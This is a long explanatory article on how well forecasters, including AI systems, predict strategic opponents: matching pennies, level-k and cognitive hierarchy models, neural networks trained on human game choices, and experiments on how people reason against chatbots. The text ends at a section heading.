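# How well can AI predict opponents who know they are being modeled?

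## What changes when an opponent knows it is being modeled?

Opponent modeling means predicting what another agent will do to choose one's own action well. For example, a poker program estimates how often a player bluffs, and a negotiator guesses the other side's lowest price. AI systems can base such predictions on far more past behavior than a person could study. But the other agent may realize it is being modeled and change its behavior, and a model that fitted its old choices will then predict the new ones poorly. Here, the forecaster is the person or AI system that makes the prediction and may act on it, and the opponent is the agent being predicted, whose interests conflict at least partly with the forecaster's.

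In a 1928 work on economic forecasting, the economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the problem with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes leaves London on the train to Dover and sees his enemy, Professor Moriarty, at the station. He expects Moriarty to take a faster special train and catch him at Dover, so he gets off at a stop on the way, and he turns out to be right. Morgenstern argued that a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and gone to the intermediate station. Holmes would then have had to foresee that and stay on to Dover, and Moriarty would have reacted again. Each man's correct prediction gives the other a reason to change his plan. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2023) quotes the passage as an early statement of level-k reasoning, a model in which a player reasons a limited number of steps about what others will do.

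*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the economist Morgenstern's view that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. He argued that a forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. The train example is different because nobody publishes a forecast, and each man knows only that a clever enemy is thinking about him.

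### Matching pennies

Game theorists study a simpler form of the contest between forecaster and opponent. In matching pennies, each chooses heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. The forecaster wins 1 point from the opponent when the choices match and loses 1 when they differ.

A best response is the action that works best against what a player expects the other side to do. If the forecaster expects heads, its best response is heads. The opponent's best response to heads is tails, the forecaster's best response to tails is tails, and the reasoning continues in a circle, as it did for Holmes.

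An opponent can end the cycle of prediction and counter-prediction with a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. In matching pennies, the forecaster gains 1 point for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. If the opponent plays heads with probability p, guessing heads earns the forecaster p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and guessing tails earns 1 − 2p. At p = 1/2 both are zero, so the forecaster has nothing to exploit. Likewise, the opponent cannot exploit a forecaster that guesses heads half the time. When both players mix equally, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, the only one in matching pennies.

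The equilibrium also gives a baseline, which is the value of the game. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) defines the value of a two-person zero-sum game as the amount one player can guarantee on average even if her opponent knows her strategy. In matching pennies, the value is zero.

Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann later solved the train chase in this way. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, sets out their payoffs. Moriarty gets 100 if both men leave the train at the same station, 0 if he goes to Dover while Holmes gets off at Canterbury, and −50 if Holmes reaches Dover alone. In equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes does so with probability 0.4. Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time, and his average payoff is 40.

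If Holmes and Moriarty each toss a fair coin, Holmes loses an average of 37.5, according to Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*. But if Moriarty knew Holmes was tossing a coin, he would go to Dover every time and raise his own average gain to 50.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when his train pulled out. Carter objects that 48% was his risk of death at the start of the journey, and that he ends it either alive or dead. In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty rides on to Dover. If both men chose their stops at random, using the equilibrium probabilities, this result would occur 36% of the time without either predicting the other. A single success like this is therefore weak evidence that Holmes, or any forecaster, can predict an opponent.

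### An opponent that plays heads 60% of the time

Suppose the opponent plays heads in 60% of rounds, with no other pattern. A forecaster with this information should guess heads every time. It wins 60% of rounds, loses 40%, and gains an average of 0.20 per round at a stake of 1.

The opponent who plays heads 60% of the time is still almost random by the usual measure, Shannon entropy, which *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) applies to strategies. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy per toss, and this opponent's play has −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or about 0.97 bits. The opponent therefore loses an average of a fifth of the stake per round with only 3% less entropy than a fair coin. When the bias is small, the forecaster's gain shrinks in proportion to it, while the entropy shortfall shrinks with its square. At 55% heads, the forecaster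 still gains 0.10 per round, although the opponent's play has 0.993 bits of entropy.

The forecaster earns the full 0.20 only if it uses its knowledge properly. In *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle*, Eliaz and Rubinstein (2011) study a game in which one player tries to guess the other's choice. They point out that if both players independently favor the same side 60 to 40, the guesser wins only 52% of rounds (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). When 55 pairs of New York University students played 24 rounds each, the guessers won about 53%, compared with the theoretical 50%. Eliaz and Rubinstein interpret even this small difference as a sign of play far from equilibrium, which a more sophisticated player could exploit further.

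Two things limit the gain even before the opponent reacts. The forecaster has to learn that the opponent plays heads 60% of the time, and after 100 rounds an observed share of 60% is only about two standard errors from 50%. Using that bias also makes the forecaster exploitable. If it always guesses heads, an opponent that notices can play tails and win every round.

If the opponent instead moves to 50%, the gain falls to zero, whatever the forecaster guesses.

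### Accurate forecasts that earn nothing

Against that reformed opponent, the forecast "heads, 50%" is exactly right. It is perfectly calibrated, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. But it lacks resolution, the degree to which forecasts separate cases that turn out differently.

A standard accuracy measure, the Brier score, contains both. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, so lower is better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the decomposition:

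Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared distance between each stated probability and the frequency observed when that probability was given, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between those observed frequencies and the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when heads and tails are equally common.

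The table applies this to matching pennies. The "alternating" opponent switches sides in 90% of rounds, so it plays heads half the time overall but follows a strong pattern.

| Opponent | Forecast of heads | Resolution | Brier score | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% heads, no pattern | always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 50% heads, no pattern | always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Alternating | always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
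| Alternating | 90% after tails, 10% after heads | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

All four forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the gains range from 0 to 0.80. *Calibeating* (2022) makes the same point with two calibrated rain forecasters, whose Brier scores are 0 and 1/4. Forecasts can also be useful without being calibrated. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes a forecaster whose forecasts have the sign reversed. They are badly calibrated but still carry information, so anyone who knows to flip them can profit.

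Resolution alone does not determine how much a forecaster earns. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that a forecast that never varies has zero resolution, but the constant "60%" in the first row still earns 0.20. In this game, a calibrated forecaster earns twice the average distance of its forecasts from 50%, so it can earn from a lopsided overall frequency as well as from patterns in the outcomes.

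Accuracy and profit therefore need separate names. Predictive advantage is how much more the forecaster gains with a model of this opponent than it could guarantee without one. In matching pennies it could guarantee zero, so its advantage against the 60% opponent is 0.20. Moriarty could guarantee 40, so knowing that Holmes is flipping a fair coin gains him 10. When the 60% opponent switches to 50%, the old forecast becomes slightly miscalibrated, with a reliability term of 0.01. Retraining removes that error but does not restore the advantage of 0.20.

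### What the opponent knows

An opponent may know that it is being modeled, how the model works, or the forecast itself. In the pennies game, an opponent that knows only that it is being modeled can play each side half the time, which reduces the forecaster's average gain to zero. If it also knows that the model always guesses the side the opponent has played most often, it can compute the next guess and play the other side. An opponent that sees the guess before moving can do the same without the calculation. In both cases the forecaster goes from gaining 0.20 per round to losing 1. Knowing the method helps the opponent less if the forecaster randomizes its guesses, because the opponent can then work out only the probability of each guess.

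According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew a related distinction in the 1950s between private predictions, which do not affect events, and public ones, which can. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a public prediction can still come true if it is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that equals the outcome it brings about. In a contest, the distinction between private and public predictions is less clear because a forecaster that acts on a private forecast reveals part of it. For example, an opponent that sees the forecaster guess heads round after round can infer the rest of the forecast.

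### Whether prediction hurts the opponent

Holmes wants to be unpredictable, but many agents want to be predictable, such as two people trying to meet without a phone. In a coordination version of the pennies game, both players win 1 when the coins match and nothing otherwise. The other player again starts at 60% heads and the forecaster again guesses heads, so both win 60% of the time. If the other player then learns of the guess, its best response is to always play heads, so the disclosure that ruined the forecast in the original game makes it correct here, and both players win every round.

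Many cases fall between the two. Eliaz and Rubinstein cite a study of the SAT and similar tests, whose writers balanced the positions of correct answers instead of randomizing them, which left a pattern that test-takers could exploit. The writers wanted to stop lucky guessing, but they did not want to mislead students who were unsure.

A forecast can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. Philosophers and social scientists call a prediction reflexive when it helps to make itself true or false by becoming known or being acted on. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example of each kind. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers who trust the forecast take that road and make the forecast wrong.

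### What a change of behavior costs

In the basic game, the opponent loses nothing by moving from 60% heads to 50%, because it has no reason to prefer either side. In most real choices, an opponent does prefer one option. Suppose it collects an extra 0.40 whenever it plays heads. In equilibrium it still plays heads 50% of the time, because its mix has to leave the forecaster indifferent between guesses, and the forecaster's payoffs have not changed. The forecaster's mix changes instead, to guessing heads 60% of the time. Being unpredictable still lowers the opponent's payoff. It earns 0.20 per round, when it could have earned 0.40 by always playing heads against a forecaster that guessed at random.

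If the extra payment is above 2, heads is the better choice whatever the forecaster guesses. The opponent then plays heads every time, and the forecaster wins every round even if the opponent knows everything about the model. More generally, a forecaster can keep its advantage after full disclosure when the opponent would lose enough by choosing differently.

Actual players let their own payoffs sway them much sooner than this theory predicts. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) ran a version of matching pennies in which one player's prize for matching on one action grows, while that player's equilibrium strategy is still to choose each action half the time. At the largest prize, six language models that reasoned before answering chose the action with the larger prize in 95 to 99.7% of replies. Human subjects in a 2001 experiment chose it 96% of the time. In many replies, the models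 computed the equilibrium correctly but still settled on a single action.

An opponent may not have enough randomness to stay unpredictable. Hubáček and colleagues prove that in any repeated two-player zero-sum game with a mixed equilibrium, such as matching pennies, equilibrium play requires random bits in proportion to the number of rounds. Earlier work they cite shows that a player with unlimited computing power can gain in proportion to the opponent's shortfall of random bits. If the forecaster's computing power is limited and secure cryptographic generators exist, the opponent can expand a short random seed into a long sequence that the forecaster can't distinguish from chance.

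A software agent can easily generate random numbers, but it still has to use them. When Foster gave six models a random number generator, all of them could closely follow a prescribed mix of choices. When the models chose their own strategy, however, several ignored the generator when they could win a larger prize. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, drew a number in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced but in only 7% when its own prize was higher. An opponent that studied half of the replies and played its best response against the other half earned about 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster could not distinguish the gain from zero against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The prompts described a one-time choice against "another participant" and gave no hint that anyone was modeling the player, so the figures measure how exploitable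 these models are without that warning.

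## How accurately does AI predict strategic choices when nobody reacts to the prediction?

To measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses when people react to its predictions, we need to know how accurate it is when they don't. Researchers have mostly studied this with one-shot games, in which strangers each make a single choice and see no results until the end. Nash equilibrium predicts these choices poorly. Models that allow for shallow reasoning and mistakes do much better, and neural networks trained on human choices do better still.

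### The number-guessing game

In the number-guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others average 50, the best guess is about 33. But if everyone works that out and picks 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning leads toward the Nash equilibrium, in which everyone picks 0.

In level-k reasoning, each player stops after some number of these steps. A level-0 player does not think about the others and picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. In general, a level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)^k.

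The economist Rosemarie Nagel published the pioneering experiment in 1995. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that her students' average guess was 36.7 when the target was two thirds of the average, and 27.1 when it was half. Nobody picked 0, and only 6% picked a number below 10. The equilibrium guess of 0 would almost certainly have lost. Two thirds of 36.7 is 24.5, so a player who knew how these students reasoned should have guessed 24 or 25, slightly above the level-2 guess.

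The cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, changes what players believe about each other. A level-2 player no longer thinks that everyone else is at level 1, but expects a mixture of levels 0 and 1 and best responds to that. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives a general formula, which for a target of two thirds becomes:

s_k = (2/3) × [g_k(0) s_0 + g_k(1) s_1 + … + g_k(k−1) s_(k−1)]

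Here s_h is the number that level h picks, and g_k(h) is the share of the other players that a level-k player believes to be at level h. The true shares follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts that needs only an average. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) reports that Camerer and his co-authors found that an average of 1.5 steps often fits human play. That average puts 22% of players at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2.

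A level-2 player then expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Their average would be 40, so she picks 26.7 instead of 22.2. A level-3 player picks 23.9 instead of 14.8. The whole population averages 33.5, fairly close to the average of 36.7 among Nagel's students.

### Noisy best responses

Both models assume that players always find the best response to their beliefs. Quantal response drops that assumption. A player is more likely to choose an option the more it pays, but sometimes chooses a worse one, especially when the difference is small. With two options, A and B, the usual formula is:

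probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × [expected payoff of A − expected payoff of B]))

When η is 0 the player tosses a coin, and as η grows the player comes closer to always choosing the better option.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) combined this noise with level-k reasoning in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. In the following game, an example from their paper, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses between A and B.

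| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| **B** | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

A level-1 player expects the other player to choose C and D equally often, so A is worth 23.5 points on average and B 24.5. With η at 0.1, the player chooses B, which is better by only 1 point, just 52% of the time. A level-2 player expects the other player, who earns more on average from C, to choose it 66% of the time at the same η. This raises B's lead to 6 points, and the level-2 player chooses B 65% of the time. In a Nash equilibrium, the player chooses B every time.

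### A neural network trained on 93,460 choices

Zhu and colleagues generated 1,208 two-player games like this one, with whole-number payoffs from 1 to 50. Studying both roles in each game gave them 2,416 choice problems, about 17 times as many as the largest earlier meta-analysis covered. In December 2023, 4,673 Americans recruited online each played 20 games, so about 39 people faced each problem.

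The network takes the eight payoffs of a game as input and predicts the share of people who choose A. In an earlier version of the study, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) report using three hidden layers of 300 units each. They trained the network on 80% of the games, used another 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the last 10%. They repeated this ten times with different random splits. The test games were therefore new to the network, although they came from the same generator as the training games.

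Zhu and colleagues score each theory by its completeness, the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that the theory achieves. The table gives these scores and a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) calculated from the earlier version's figures.

| Model | Completeness | Typical error in the predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0% | 30 points |
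| Nash equilibrium | 22% | 40 points |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% | 15 points |
| Level 2 with noise, risk aversion and beliefs about others' noise | 86% | 13 points |
| The same level-2 model, with a network setting both kinds of noise for each game | 96% | 10 points |
| The same, with a network also setting the mix of levels | 97% | 10 points |
| Neural network alone | 100% | 9 points |

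Nash equilibrium has a larger typical error than a constant forecast of 50%, because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same option when people split. Its 22% is an R², a different measure that is higher when predictions get the direction right. Most of the improvement over equilibrium comes from simple behavioral theory, in which people take a single step of reasoning, choose with some noise and dislike risk. The best fixed theory has a typical error of 13 points, and the network reduces it to 9.

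Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because, with only 39 people per problem, the observed share differs from the true one by chance. By a rough calculation, this sampling error accounts for more than half of the network's squared error. The network is probably close to the limit of how well anyone could predict the average player in these games.

Predicting one person's choice is harder than predicting the share of people who make it, as with the opponent who played heads 60% of the time. The 30-point error in the first row implies that the shares are on average at most 30 points from an even split. Without information about the particular player, a forecaster that always guessed the more popular option would therefore be right at most about 80% of the time.

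### Harder games, noisier choices

The hybrid models in the table show that the network improved on the older theories mainly by varying the amount of noise from game to game, which those theories keep fixed. When Zhu and colleagues let a network adjust the noise to the payoffs but kept everyone at level 2, completeness rose from 86% to 96%. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well added only one more point. People's own mistakes in choosing a best response mattered more here than their beliefs about the other side's mistakes.

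The researchers then looked for features of a game that predict how noisy people's choices are, and combined them into a complexity index. People chose more consistently when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. Their choices were noisier when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, when payoffs varied a lot, and when one player could earn much more than the other. The same was true when an option's advantages and disadvantages nearly cancelled out. In the example above, B pays 17 more than A if the other player chooses C and 15 less if the other player chooses D, for an average gain of 1.

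To check the index, Zhu and colleagues gave 500 new games to 1,008 new people. In games with a higher index, participants took longer to choose and were less sure that they had chosen well, though both correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24). Although it was trained only on the first experiment, the hybrid model in which a network set all the parameters had a typical error of 9 points on the new games, compared with 13 for the best fixed theory.

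In complex games, people's choices depend less on the difference in payoffs and are split more evenly between the options, which makes them harder to predict.

### Games unlike the training data

The 500 new games came from the same generator as the old ones. Manning and Horton set a harder test. In their starting game, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to reason to different depths, and weighted these instructions so that the mixture of answers matched a set of fewer than 200 human choices.

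Months later, the researchers designed 883,320 variants with different ranges, bonuses and rules for winning the bonus. In some, the players competed for the bonus, and in others they could both win it. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and, after exclusions, had choices from 4,249 people, about three per game. On average, the instructed model gave the choices people made 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without instructions, 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium. It did about equally well in competitive and cooperative games.

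The instructed model's advantage over a forecast that treats every number as equally likely was only 1.22 times. Such a forecast would therefore have beaten the equilibrium, the cognitive hierarchy model and the uninstructed GPT-4o, which are all penalized heavily when they are confident and wrong. People chose the number the instructed model rated most likely 24% of the time, while a random guess would have been right about 9% of the time. The model showed real skill in unfamiliar games, but far less than the network showed on familiar ones.

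The instructions had to describe how people reason. When Manning and Horton instead told the model to imitate historical figures or personality types, it sometimes matched the human choices in one game but failed in others.

Centaur covers a much wider range of behavior. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They tested it on participants it had not seen, giving it each person's earlier choices in the session. Centaur gave the choice the person actually made next a typical probability of 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for cognitive models built for each task. It also predicted choices better than Llama in several kinds of experiment missing from its training data,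 including a study of economic games.

Most of Centaur's training data concern individual learning and decisions, and Binz and colleagues plan to add more economic games. In one of their tests, Centaur took the role of participants in a study who had to predict the choices of either a human or an artificial agent in four economic games. It was right about the humans 64% of the time but about the artificial agent only 35%. Binz and colleagues count this as a success because human participants showed the same pattern. It also means that a forecaster trained on people may do badly against a machine.

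Critics dispute what Centaur's accuracy shows about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior without proposing any mechanism of cognition, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns about Centaur as a possible unified theory of cognition. This dispute doesn't matter to a forecaster who needs only a good guess in a familiar setting, but a model without a mechanism gives little reason to trust its forecast of what people will do once they know they are being modeled.

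### How far language models think people reason

A language model can also play the number-guessing game itself, and its guess gives some evidence of how it expects people to reason. Alekseenko and colleagues had five models from 2024 play 16 versions of the game that earlier researchers had run with people. Each model played each version 50 times, after reading a description of the other players. Four of the models usually guessed lower than the people had, and the researchers conclude that these models overestimate how sophisticated their opponents are. The fifth, a small Llama model, mostly guessed higher.

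But guessing below the human average is not necessarily a mistake, because the winning number is also below that average. The table compares the models' average guesses in four versions of the game with the number that would have won against the human average, ignoring the small effect of the model's own guess.

| Other players (target) | Human average | Winning number | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
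|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students (half) | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 42.1 |
| Nagel's students (two thirds) | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students (two thirds) | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| Game theory conference audience (two thirds) | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 37.8 |

By this standard, the results are more mixed. All the models except Llama guessed far too low against the game theorists, as if they overestimated the theorists' reasoning. They also guessed too low against Nagel's students when the target was two thirds of the average. But against the economics students, three of them guessed slightly too high, as if they underestimated the students' reasoning. When the target was half the average, Gemini's guess was almost exactly right.

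The guesses are also an imperfect measure of what the models expect. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose. The four models' average guesses still ranged from 10 to 26. People make the same mistake. In the original two-player experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of conference attendees chose 0. The prompt may have contributed to the models' higher guesses, because it told each model that it had the same skills and knowledge as the other players.

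*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the two-thirds game. Of these, 21 changed their guess depending on the opponent, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. A guess of 20 is right if people average 30, which is close to the economics students' average. Kim describes the difference as a sign of self-awareness, but it would also appear if the models had learned that machines reason further than people.

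### Predicting the spread of choices

Correctly predicting the most common choice may not be enough to choose the best response. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the offer is rejected. Suppose the sum is 100, and 60% of people accept any offer of at least 30, while the rest insist on at least 50. A player who plans only for the most common type offers 30 and keeps 70 if the offer is accepted, which earns 42 on average. Offering 50 would earn more, because everyone would accept and the player would always keep 50.

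Language models tend to miss much of the variety in human choices. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared eight language models with people in five classic economic games, including the ultimatum game. The models often gave typical human answers, but too consistently. The researchers also tested decision models, a new type of AI that assigns a probability to each option instead of writing text. The four strongest came closer to the full range of human choices than the language models in 79 of 80 comparisons, but they were worse at picking out the most typical answer.

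Making a language model's answers more random does not reproduce the mix of reasoning levels found in human groups. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) varied the settings of Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models, in the number-guessing game and a game about contributing to a shared fund. More random sampling spread the answers out, but around a single level of reasoning, whereas human groups contain players at several levels.

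More capable models may not be better stand-ins for people either. Saxena and colleagues warn that frontier models often become too rational on economic tests to represent ordinary players. They add that both kinds of model had probably seen the published human results during training, so accuracy on classic games may partly reflect memory. The new games used by Zhu and colleagues and by Manning and Horton therefore provide better evidence.

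### Players with no reason to hide

The participants in these two large experiments played against each other, not against the forecaster. Zhu and colleagues paid a bonus based on one randomly chosen game with another participant. Manning and Horton recorded their model's predictions before people played but did not show them to anyone. Participants could not gain by being hard to predict. They also never played the same game twice. Neither study measured how much a player could have earned by using the forecasts.

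Zhu and colleagues also used only games that have an equilibrium in which both players choose a single action with certainty. This excludes games like matching pennies, so the network's accuracy was measured on games in which players have less need to randomize.

Nagel's experiment illustrates how quickly a good forecast can go out of date. As her students saw the results of each round and played again, their numbers fell toward 0. If everyone in the second round had picked 24.5, two thirds of the first round's average, the winning number would have been 16.3. A forecaster that repeated its winning guess from the first round would have done no better than anyone else.

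## Do people reason differently when the opponent is an AI?

Models that predict human choices well have mostly learned from games between people. If people reason differently against a machine, those models may predict them badly once they know they are playing one. The evidence is mixed. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, found that students chose lower numbers in the number-guessing game against chatbots than against each other. But Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, found that people hardly changed their strategies when language models joined a tournament.

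### Ability and beliefs

A player's level of reasoning can change with the opponent even if her ability stays the same. Her ability limits how many steps ahead she can reason, but the number she actually uses also depends on how far she expects the others to go. If she can reason five steps ahead but expects the others to stop after two, her best response is to stop after three.

*Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2017) introduced a way to separate players' reasoning ability from their beliefs about their opponents, and a 2020 version with Janezic developed it further. The student participants played a version of Manning and Horton's starting game. Each player requests 11 to 20 tokens and gets a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. A player who ignores the opponent requests 20. Each step of reasoning lowers the request by one, down to the equilibrium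 at 11.

The researchers divided 120 students in Barcelona into a stronger and a weaker group, using their field of study in some sessions and a reasoning test in others. Students in both groups asked for less when their opponent came from the stronger group. The stronger students also adjusted to what their opponents believed, asking for less against a weaker student who knew he was facing the stronger group than against one who had chosen his number while playing someone in his own group. A forecaster has to make the same adjustment, because people's choices against it depend on how clever they think it is.

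Eighty students then took a tutorial that explained how repeated reasoning leads to 11, and played again against people who had not taken it. Weaker students who faced the stronger group now asked for 1.92 fewer tokens on average, which shows that their own understanding had limited them earlier, not only their beliefs about these opponents. Stronger students who faced the weaker group did not change their requests significantly, which suggests that they had already reasoned as far as they thought useful. Against opponents from their own group, stronger students asked for 0.71 fewer tokens and weaker students for 0.85 fewer.

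If people see an AI as a strong reasoner, they may want to reason further in response, but only those who aren't already at the limit of their ability can.

### Rational but unpredictable opponents

Level-k models assume that every player expects the others to reason less far than she does, so they cannot represent someone who thinks her opponent is smarter than she is. In *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021) looked for people who consider an opponent rational but cannot work out what that opponent will do.

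One study compared how much University of Toronto students valued two games. In the simpler game, the opponent has an action that is best whatever the participant does, so a participant who trusts the opponent to be rational can count on earning $12. In the larger game, a participant who can follow the opponent's reasoning expects more than $12, but an unexpected move can leave her with nothing. Someone who values the simpler game at least as highly as the larger one reveals that she cannot predict the opponent.

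The researchers measured these values by having participants choose between playing each game and taking various fixed sums. Among the 161 participants whose answers passed consistency checks, 53% of comparisons showed this inability to predict. The share was 64% when participants appeared confident that the opponent was rational. One participant wrote, "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum."

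Each participant considered two possible opponents, an undergraduate and a doctoral student in economics. About 70% could predict both opponents or neither, 18% could predict only the doctoral student, and 12% only the undergraduate, so a more sophisticated opponent was not necessarily harder to predict.

All these opponents were human, but many people might see an AI in the same way. If they do, level-k reasoning gives a forecaster little guidance. In the larger game, 71% of choices were still the action that pays best against a random opponent, but 20% were actions that a level-k player would never choose.

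### Students against ChatGPT and Claude

In April 2024, Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 university students play a three-player number-guessing game, with a target of two thirds of the average and a prize of £3. Each student played it once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude, which the instructions described as "advanced generative artificial intelligence chatbots".

| | Against students | Against chatbots |
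|---|---|---|
| Average choice | 29 | 23 |
| Share who chose 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| Average choice, leaving out zeros | 30.5 | 27.2 |

The 6-point difference between the averages is statistically significant (p = 0.004), and much of it comes from the additional students who chose zero. Half of the students chose a lower number against the chatbots, by 18.2 on average, while 38% chose a higher one, by 7.3 on average.

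Students played all the games against people first, so practice may explain part of the difference. In three of the four sessions, they had already played several other versions before the relevant game against people, which should reduce this problem. In those sessions alone, the difference between the averages falls to 4.1 and is no longer significant (p = 0.153). The evidence for an increase in zeros is somewhat stronger, with their share rising from 5.6% to 16.7% (p = 0.066).

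Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute the shift mainly to the strongest reasoners, as the tutorial experiment would suggest. They put a sixth of the students in this group, based on tests such as whether they recognized that 0 can never lose in a two-player game. More than a third of the group chose 0 against the chatbots, compared with 10% of the other students (p = 0.066). But they also report that this group made only 36% of the zero choices.

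Of the eleven students who chose 0 against the chatbots, six explained that a language model could reason its way to that answer. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize.

Both chatbots actually chose 50, the average of a random guess. In this three-player game, any number below the other two players' shared choice wins, so every student who picked a number below 50 won. Even 0 would win, because it brings the average down to 33.3 and the target to 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Students who overestimated the chatbots therefore did no worse for it. Choosing 0 is safe for anyone who expects two chatbots to give the same answer, however far they reason.

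The models were GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which are now more than three years old. The later models that Kim tested typically guessed 20 against humans. If two chatbots each chose 20, a student who picked 23, the average in this experiment, would lose, but a student who picked 0 would still win. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) reports that frontier models predict different behavior from human and artificial opponents, and that they limit how deeply they reason when left to choose the depth. Teo found that the level at which Qwen models play depends on their size. People told only that they face "an AI" therefore cannot know how deeply it will reason.

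### What the shift does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster has learned from games between these students that they choose 29 on average. When the students know they are playing against chatbots, the forecaster's estimate is 6 points too high. If everyone in a large group lowered their choice by 6, the winning number would fall from 19.3 to 15.3.

Predictions of individual choices lose much less accuracy, because people's choices vary so widely. The standard deviation was 17.3 in both games, so a forecaster that predicts 29 for everyone has a typical error of 17.3 when the students play each other and 18.3 when they play the chatbots (the square root of 17.3² + 6²).

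If the forecaster assumed that everyone reasons a little further, it could predict the average choice correctly, but it would still predict no zeros, which account for much of the change. In the cognitive hierarchy model, lowering the average choice from 29 to 23 requires raising the average number of reasoning steps from about 2.1 to 3.2. Even with that higher average, the most sophisticated players in the model choose about 15.

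A better correction would add a separate type of player who expects AI opponents to choose 0 and so chooses 0 too. The forecaster could use games between people and AIs to estimate how common this type is. New data could restore much of the lost accuracy because some of the students replaced one predictable choice with another. In matching pennies, by contrast, an opponent who switches to random play leaves no pattern to learn.

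These students also had no reason to hide how they were thinking. They knew their opponents were AIs, but nobody told them that an AI was predicting their choices, and the chatbots had chosen two months earlier.

### Opponents with an AI advisor

People may also reason further against a human opponent who has help from an AI. Di Cagno and Lin (2025), in *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?*, gave some participants in a four-stage guessing game an advisor that used ChatGPT and level-k theory. Participants who competed against these advised players overestimated the AI's abilities and reasoned to higher levels in response. The advice helped some players more than others, depending on their scores in a test of whether people check their intuitive answers. A forecast based only on how people play without AI could therefore be wrong about both the advised players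 and their opponents.

### A tournament in which people hardly changed

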